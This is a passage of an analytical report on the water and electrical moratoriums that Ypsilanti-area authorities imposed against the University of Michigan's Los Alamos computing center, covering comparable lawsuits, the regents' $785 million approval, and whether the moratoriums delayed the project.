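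The university had little reason to sue quickly. In March 2026, The Detroit News reported that construction wouldn't begin until late 2027 or 2028, well after the moratorium's first 12 months end. U-M has also reopened its choice of cooling system. If it sued before requesting a specific amount of water, YCUA could argue that the case was premature because it had not rejected a complete application. Waiting does U-M little harm as long as YCUA ends the moratorium on time, and meanwhile the threat of a lawsuit gives the utility's board a reason not to extend it.

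### The lawsuit against Gibraltar

Raedan Acquisition, a private developer, sued over a one-year moratorium in Gibraltar, a small city south of Detroit. It alleges that officials imposed the moratorium unlawfully, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*. Allnutt (2026) reports in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* that the company proposes a 100-megawatt data center on the former McLouth Steel site. U-M's center would use the same amount of power at full size. Both articles date from August 2026, when the case had just begun.

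Gibraltar paused the development itself, while YCUA paused the service a development would need. The legal questions differ accordingly.

| | Zoning pause | Utility service pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Approval to use land for a data center | New water and sewer commitments |
| Source of the power | The Michigan Zoning Enabling Act | For YCUA, Act 233 and its service contracts |
| Good reasons for it | Noise, location, traffic, and time to write new rules | Capacity, water quality, and the cost of service |
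| Effect on U-M | None, because U-M is exempt | Binding if the utility's reasons are lawful |
| Likely objections | The city excluded a lawful use or took away rights the owner already had | The utility broke its duty to serve, or discriminated |
| Likely result if the applicant wins | The city must consider the proposal | The utility must consider the request for service |

A Michigan zoning ordinance may not totally prohibit a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, unless the community has no suitable location or the use is illegal (MCL 125.3207). WKAR's *Michigan towns grappling with data centers get new planning guide* (2026) explains that local governments therefore can't simply ban data centers. This rule covers zoning ordinances and zoning decisions, so U-M couldn't easily use it against YCUA. Gibraltar may have a good defense against the same objection, because a one-year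 pause isn't necessarily a total prohibition.

Lawsuits over land-use moratoriums elsewhere, described in WilmerHale's client alert, suggest other arguments that might work against a utility. In Texas, a developer sued Hill County for $100 million, arguing that the county had no power to impose a pause. The commissioners repealed the pause two weeks after adopting it, and the developer later dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, so no court tested Professor Paterson's view that the county stood on "good grounds". YCUA is in a better position on this point because nobody doubts its authority over its own water and sewer service.

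In North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after Chatham County confirmed in a permit that the zoning allowed it. The developer argues that a later moratorium can't take away its right to build. A utility that has signed will-serve letters is likely to face the same argument. U-M has also spent money, about $6.7 million on the Textile Road land by the township's figures, but it has no known will-serve letter from YCUA. Blackburn's public reassurances in 2025 were much weaker than such a letter.

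In California, a developer argues that Imperial County needed a "current and immediate threat" to justify its emergency moratorium. At a hearing on July 28, 2026, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm it was trying to prevent. YCUA didn't use an emergency ordinance, so it wouldn't have to meet that standard, but a Michigan judge could easily ask what harm would result from processing U-M's application. YCUA's engineers could describe the harm from a data center that sent 5 million gallons a day to the sewers, but to show harm from U-M's computing center, they would first have to find a pipe or pump station that couldn't handle its load.

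## What happened to the projects after the vote

U-M kept planning its computing center during the moratorium. In August 2026 it chose the riverside site on Textile Road that Ypsilanti Township had opposed for a year, and in November its regents approved up to $785 million in construction costs. The township responded with a second moratorium, on electrical equipment, and promised to sue.

### U-M chooses Textile Road

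From February to July 2026, U-M studied the Willow Run site again at the township's request. The township sought allies during the same months, but Winters wrote in June that its appeals to county, state and federal officials had won support only from State Representative Jimmie Wilson Jr., according to Ypsilanti Township.

Congresswoman Dingell pressed the university for answers, but the township wanted her to oppose the project outright. In a June 24 letter, she asked U-M and Los Alamos at least 17 questions, including which sites they were still considering, how the center would affect the township's police and emergency services, and how they would protect residents if it was a "Tier 1" target, the label the trustees had used in March (Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell, 2026). She also quoted a December 2024 memo to the state board that approved U-M's grant, which described the project as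 occupying 20 acres.

By June U-M controlled 144 acres. It now intends to leave about 80% of the 124-acre parcel, including the riverfront, as green space and to build the center on the remaining 25 acres or so. An electrical substation would go on the original 20 acres. The developed area would total about 45 acres, a little over twice what the memo described.

The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti data center fight continues after township meeting* (2026) describes a packed township meeting on July 15, where residents and officials renewed their pledge to block the project. On August 11, U-M announced that it had chosen Textile Road. According to Michigan Public (2026), its reasons were the zoning, room to develop, and nearby power and data lines. Stumbo had learned of the land purchase in March by text message, and township officials told Gardner (2026) that they also learned of the site decision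 by text, moments before the announcement. Stumbo called the decision "offensive, disgusting and gross to our community". She and others objected that U-M was putting the center in one of the county's poorer communities, where income per person is $36,000, compared with $53,000 countywide.

The University of Michigan says it rejected Willow Run because of contamination, complicated real estate and a lack of local government support. The township is partly responsible for the lack of support. Its leaders told the regents in February that they preferred Willow Run, but on March 31 the trustees voted to oppose a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township. However, U-M had completed its purchase on Textile Road less than two weeks before that vote, while it was supposedly still considering both sites. The trustees therefore had good reason to doubt that Willow Run was a serious option, and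 the contamination would have been a problem whatever they did.

U-M also points out that the township had approved a large Amazon distribution center on the Textile Road land. That approval weakens any claim that the land should stay empty, but a resident could reasonably accept a warehouse and object to a weapons laboratory.

Dingell said U-M had "rebuffed these concerns" and was ignoring residents' pleas. U-M Regent Paul Brown sided with the township. He called for a halt because the university had not involved the community enough, and he asked residents to phone him.

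### The moratorium on electrical equipment

On August 18, a week after the announcement, the township's trustees adopted a 180-day moratorium on new major electrical infrastructure. *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures* (Braddock, 2026) calls it a six-month pause on large structures. In September, LeClaire (2026) referred to a "new pause on construction" in *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium*, but the article describes only the 180-day electrical moratorium. A general ban on construction would not have stopped U-M. Stumbo told LeClaire that the university doesn't have to go through local planning, fire safety checks or building permits.

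The township therefore targeted equipment that DTE Energy, the electric utility, would own. DTE is a private company and doesn't share U-M's constitutional independence. It would build a substation for the data center at U-M's expense. *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the project might also need new transmission corridors, wider easements and towers. The article says the substation would "generate" enough power for 80,000 homes, but substations only convert and distribute power.

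The data center also depends more on electricity than on water, because no cooling design would let it run without its 50 to 100 megawatts. Unlike YCUA, the township can consider the neighbors, and it says the substation site is 500 feet from a low- to moderate-income housing community.

The township's legal position is weaker than its practical one. Michigan's transmission line certification law, Act 30 of 1995, lets the state Public Service Commission approve a line despite a conflicting local ordinance. That law may not help with the substation, but DTE could argue that the university's exemption covers equipment that is on university land, paid for by the university and serving only the university. The township would reply that DTE would own the equipment. No court is known to have ruled on this moratorium, and the township's position is probably strongest for new structures outside U-M's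 property.

The moratorium's timing also limits its effect. If the 180 days began on the night of the vote, the moratorium ends around February 14, 2027. U-M doesn't expect to finish its site design until March or start construction until late 2027, so the moratorium would have to last much longer to delay any work. Winters told LeClaire that the township was reviewing whether its land-use rules fit such a project and that 180 days was "a reasonable amount of time". New permanent rules for substations could matter more than the moratorium if the trustees adopt them before it ends.

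### Town halls and the archaeological warning

U-M held a town hall in the township on September 9, the first in which its leaders discussed the project, according to CBS News' *Ypsilanti Township residents oppose University of Michigan data center plan* (2026). Five university officials and one from DTE sat on the panel. Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026) reports that the crowd cursed and insulted them, and that Ceccio tried to explain the need for the center despite constant interruptions. U-M had said it wanted to begin a dialogue, but Michigan Public concluded that none took place.

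Allnutt (2026) reports in *University of Michigan's Ypsilanti Township computing center plans meet with anger* that a university representative acknowledged "enormous anger" and "enormous distrust". The distrust is understandable because U-M had chosen the site a month before the meeting. Residents could still influence the cooling, noise and landscaping, but many wanted to discuss whether U-M should build there at all. A second town hall on October 1 drew more protest, and the township then asked for a joint meeting with the university.

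In late August the township raised a new objection, saying the site might be a Native American burial ground. On October 16 the United Tribes of Michigan passed a resolution supporting the township "as it seeks to guide this potential development" and backing its demand that tribes be consulted first. The resolution did not oppose the data center itself.

In November the state's historic preservation office called the area "highly archaeologically sensitive", and U-M was working with an archaeologist to assess whether the site holds artifacts or human remains, according to Michigan Public's *Ypsilanti Township data center site is 'highly archaeologically sensitive'* (2026). The office's warning did not report a find.

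This objection could be more troublesome for U-M than the water moratorium, because the university can't design around it in the same way. Los Alamos is due to contribute $300 million, so the center is quite likely to count as a federal undertaking. If so, Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act would require a federal agency to consult tribes and consider possible harm before the project goes ahead. But Section 106 governs how agencies decide and doesn't forbid them to build. U-M also plans to leave most of the parcel undeveloped, so it might be able to move a building away from a small find. Human remains across the middle of the site would be a much bigger problem.

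### The regents' approval

The regents approved the center 7 to 1 on November 19. Allnutt (2026), in *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*, reports that local officials and residents objected to noise, generator emissions and risks to the Huron River, but doesn't list YCUA's capacity, the official reason for the water moratorium, among their objections.

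Brown cast the only vote against the plan. He asked his colleagues to pause and said he believed U-M could find a community that would welcome the center, according to Cedar News' *University of Michigan regents approve computing center plan for Ypsilanti Township* (2026). Moving to such a community would have solved the problem of local consent, but U-M would have had to repeat a search that had already taken more than a year, for a site with a high-voltage line and municipal water.

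The $785 million covers construction. The whole project should cost $1.25 billion, made up as follows:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Financing arranged by U-M | $630 million |
| Los Alamos | $300 million |
| U-M's direct contribution | $220 million |
| State of Michigan grant | $100 million |

The state's share is uncertain. According to the Michigan Economic Development Corporation, the state and the university had not finalized the grant by October 1, 2025, when the budget year began. Losing it would remove 8% of the budget, which would hurt the project but probably not stop it, given its other funding.

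Planetizen's *A price cannot be put on democracy* (2026) reports that about 90% of the center's energy will go to Los Alamos. At full size that would be about 90 megawatts, leaving 10 for the university's own research. If cooling water is split in the same proportion, Los Alamos would also use about 450,000 of the 500,000 gallons a day that Ceccio announced. Regent Carl Meyers emphasized the center's research on cancer, clean energy and extreme weather. Los Alamos does some research of that kind too, but these figures make it hard to present the center as mainly an academic project.

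The regents voted before the university had finished its environmental studies, which are due to run until March 2027. They can still change or cancel the plan, since construction is about a year away, but abandoning a project is harder after approving its budget.

### What U-M offered and why the township refused

*U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback* (Nissen, 2026) reports that the regents' resolution came with $5 million for community partnerships in the Ypsilanti area, which U-M would spend over five years. U-M had also published a "Responsible Development Pledge", promising to pay the project's infrastructure costs, protect electricity customers and natural resources, and support local jobs. It expects about 300 union construction jobs, more than 200 permanent research positions and 30 to 50 technical support roles. It has also promised walking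 paths, and backup generators that would carry only 10% of the center's load and burn a fuel made from vegetable oil.

The cash is a small part of the project, at $1 million a year, or about $18.50 for each of the township's 54,000 residents if none of it goes to the city or other neighbors. Local officials might not be impressed, because a taxable building of the same value would normally bring in far more. U-M doesn't pay property tax, but a private company that owned a $785 million building would owe about $15.7 million a year. This assumes a rate of 40 mills ($40 for each $1,000 of taxable value), which is plausible for business property, and Michigan taxes property on half its market value. The township's own loss is smaller than that, because most of the tax would go to schools, the county and other public bodies, and a private developer might have negotiated a tax break.

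Township officials refused the money and didn't ask for a larger sum. At a panel discussion the township held on the day of the regents' vote, Winters said that "a price cannot be put on environmental justice, clean air, and democracy". Another reply, *We don't want your community benefits*, became the headline of Allnutt (2026). The refusal is consistent with the trustees' position since March that the center shouldn't be in the township at all. They may also have worried that taking the money would look like consent while they were preparing to sue.

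By refusing, the trustees lose their best chance to decide where the money goes, since U-M can probably give it to local groups without the township's agreement. The trustees could have tried to negotiate terms that would apply only if their legal challenge failed, though U-M might have insisted that they drop the challenge first.

The infrastructure pledge is more relevant to YCUA than the $5 million. If U-M pays for every pipe and pump its center needs, existing customers avoid most of the cross-subsidy that the moratorium is meant to prevent. But a pledge on a website isn't a contract, so YCUA would need the same promise in a service agreement, with terms for what happens if the university uses less water than it reserved.

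### The township's threatened lawsuit

The township threatened to sue shortly before the regents voted. After the vote, Samilton reported that the township said it would sue. In the last week of November, township officials were still promising to use "every legal means necessary", but there was no known court filing.

The township hasn't publicly set out a detailed legal theory. A direct challenge to U-M's zoning exemption would probably fail, for the reasons Michigan courts have given for over a century. The township might do better to argue more narrowly that a building isn't really a university building if Los Alamos is a tenant and uses 90% of the energy. U-M would answer that it owns the building and that research with a national laboratory is an ordinary university activity. It has published nearly 2,000 papers with Los Alamos staff. The university's argument is stronger, but a judge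 couldn't dismiss the township's by citing old cases about classrooms and dormitories.

The township could also sue over archaeology or environmental review. Even if it won, an agency would usually have to redo the review, which could delay U-M by months without stopping the center.

### Thor Equities and the Augusta Township referendum

In Michigan, a rezoning that residents challenge by petition doesn't take effect until voters approve it (MCL 125.3402). Thor therefore lacked the zoning to build its Augusta Township project from April until the August 2026 referendum, so YCUA's water moratorium can't have delayed the project during those months.

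How much the moratorium mattered to Thor after that depends on the referendum. If voters rejected the rezoning, the company would have had no lawful site, so YCUA would have had no project to serve. Approval would have made water and sewer service one of the main remaining obstacles, with more than eight months of the moratorium's minimum term left.

In that second case, the moratorium would probably hurt Thor more than U-M. A private developer usually has to show lenders and future tenants that a site has water, while U-M can borrow on the whole university's credit. Thor's demand is also two to six times U-M's, depending on the estimate, so a promise of service matters more to it. Thor is not known to have blamed the moratorium for a change of plan.

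### Whether the moratorium delayed U-M

U-M's published schedule shows when the university would need something from YCUA. The table compares that schedule with the moratorium's first 12 months, which end on April 22, 2027.

| Stage | Planned dates | What U-M needs from YCUA | Overlap with the first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site studies and design | September 2026 to March 2027 | Information about pipes and capacity, which YCUA may still give | All of it |
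| Final design and first purchases | January to July 2027 | A firm figure for how much water and sewer capacity it can have | Nearly four months |
| Construction | From late 2027 | A small temporary supply, and permission to connect | None |
| First operations | 2030 | Cooling water and sewer service | None |

The center won't need cooling water until about three years after the moratorium could end. Construction crews need water sooner, for concrete, dust control and testing pipes, but they won't start until at least several months after April 2027. They could also truck in water if they had to.

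Before YCUA's vote, the announced start of construction was late 2027 or 2028, and U-M now says late 2027. Unless the university had privately hoped to start sooner, the moratorium had caused no visible delay by November.

The township's objections to the site may have delayed U-M more than the moratorium did. The university did extra studies at Willow Run from August 2025 to July 2026, but it limited the delay by working until April 2026 on a design that could fit any site.

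The moratorium could start to matter during final design, between January and July 2027, when U-M has to choose its cooling equipment. The right choice depends on how much water it can get. If YCUA still couldn't say how much water it would provide by July, U-M could wait, or it could order dry coolers and accept higher electricity bills. Extending the moratorium into 2028 would be more serious, because the university would then be putting up a building without an approved sewer connection.

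### Whether U-M could manage without YCUA

U-M has few other sources of water. It has promised not to use the most obvious ones, local groundwater and the Huron River. It could break the groundwater promise, but that would help its opponents.

Its idea of cooling with reclaimed wastewater would also leave it dependent on YCUA. The obvious source is YCUA's treatment plant, and the leftover water from the cooling towers would still have to go into a sewer.

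Dry cooling would reduce U-M's dependence on the utility the most. U-M could store water for fires in a tank and truck away a few thousand gallons of sewage a day, which would be expensive and odd for a $1.25 billion building, but physically possible. A permanent refusal of service therefore might not stop the center, although it would almost certainly bring the lawsuit that U-M threatened in April.

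### Whether the moratorium gave YCUA bargaining power

U-M's change of mind about cooling is the best evidence that the moratorium had an effect. On April 21 the university was demanding that YCUA process its requests for water, but by July 10, eleven weeks after the vote, it was exploring a cooling system that might need almost none. Uncertainty about its water supply would be an obvious reason to look for a design that uses less.

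U-M says it is evaluating cooling technologies "in response to community feedback" about water and energy, and hasn't cited the moratorium as its reason. Its project timeline doesn't mention the moratorium, and the only entry for April 2026 is a student town hall. The university had an incentive not to credit YCUA, since it maintains that the moratorium is unlawful, but its explanation could also be true. Residents had complained about water for months, Dingell had sent her questions two weeks before the July letter, and U-M had just finished the stage of design that didn't depend on a site. The moratorium probably added to the pressure, but the change might well have happened without it.

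The moratorium didn't influence the choice of site. U-M chose Textile Road almost four months after YCUA's vote, and moving to Willow Run wouldn't have avoided the moratorium, because that site is also in the township.

YCUA's bargaining power should be greatest in the first half of 2027, when U-M will want a firm answer about capacity. In return, YCUA could ask for a limit on peak-day use, payment for new pipes and a guaranteed minimum bill. It can negotiate these terms only if it knows by then how much its pipes can carry. Once the university has ordered dry coolers, it will have little reason to accept such terms, though YCUA will also have much less to worry about.

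YCUA also has to want an agreement. The township's trustees oppose the data center on any terms, and two of them sit on YCUA's board. If those two treat the moratorium as a way to keep the center out, they will have no reason to trade it for good terms, and YCUA's other customers could end up with the center built anyway and no agreement. The other three commissioners could outvote them.

The moratorium may have had its largest effect on unnamed developers. Some that had asked YCUA about capacity may have looked elsewhere after the vote, and a company that had only made inquiries would have no reason to announce this. YCUA could let others check by publishing how many inquiries it received before and after April 22.
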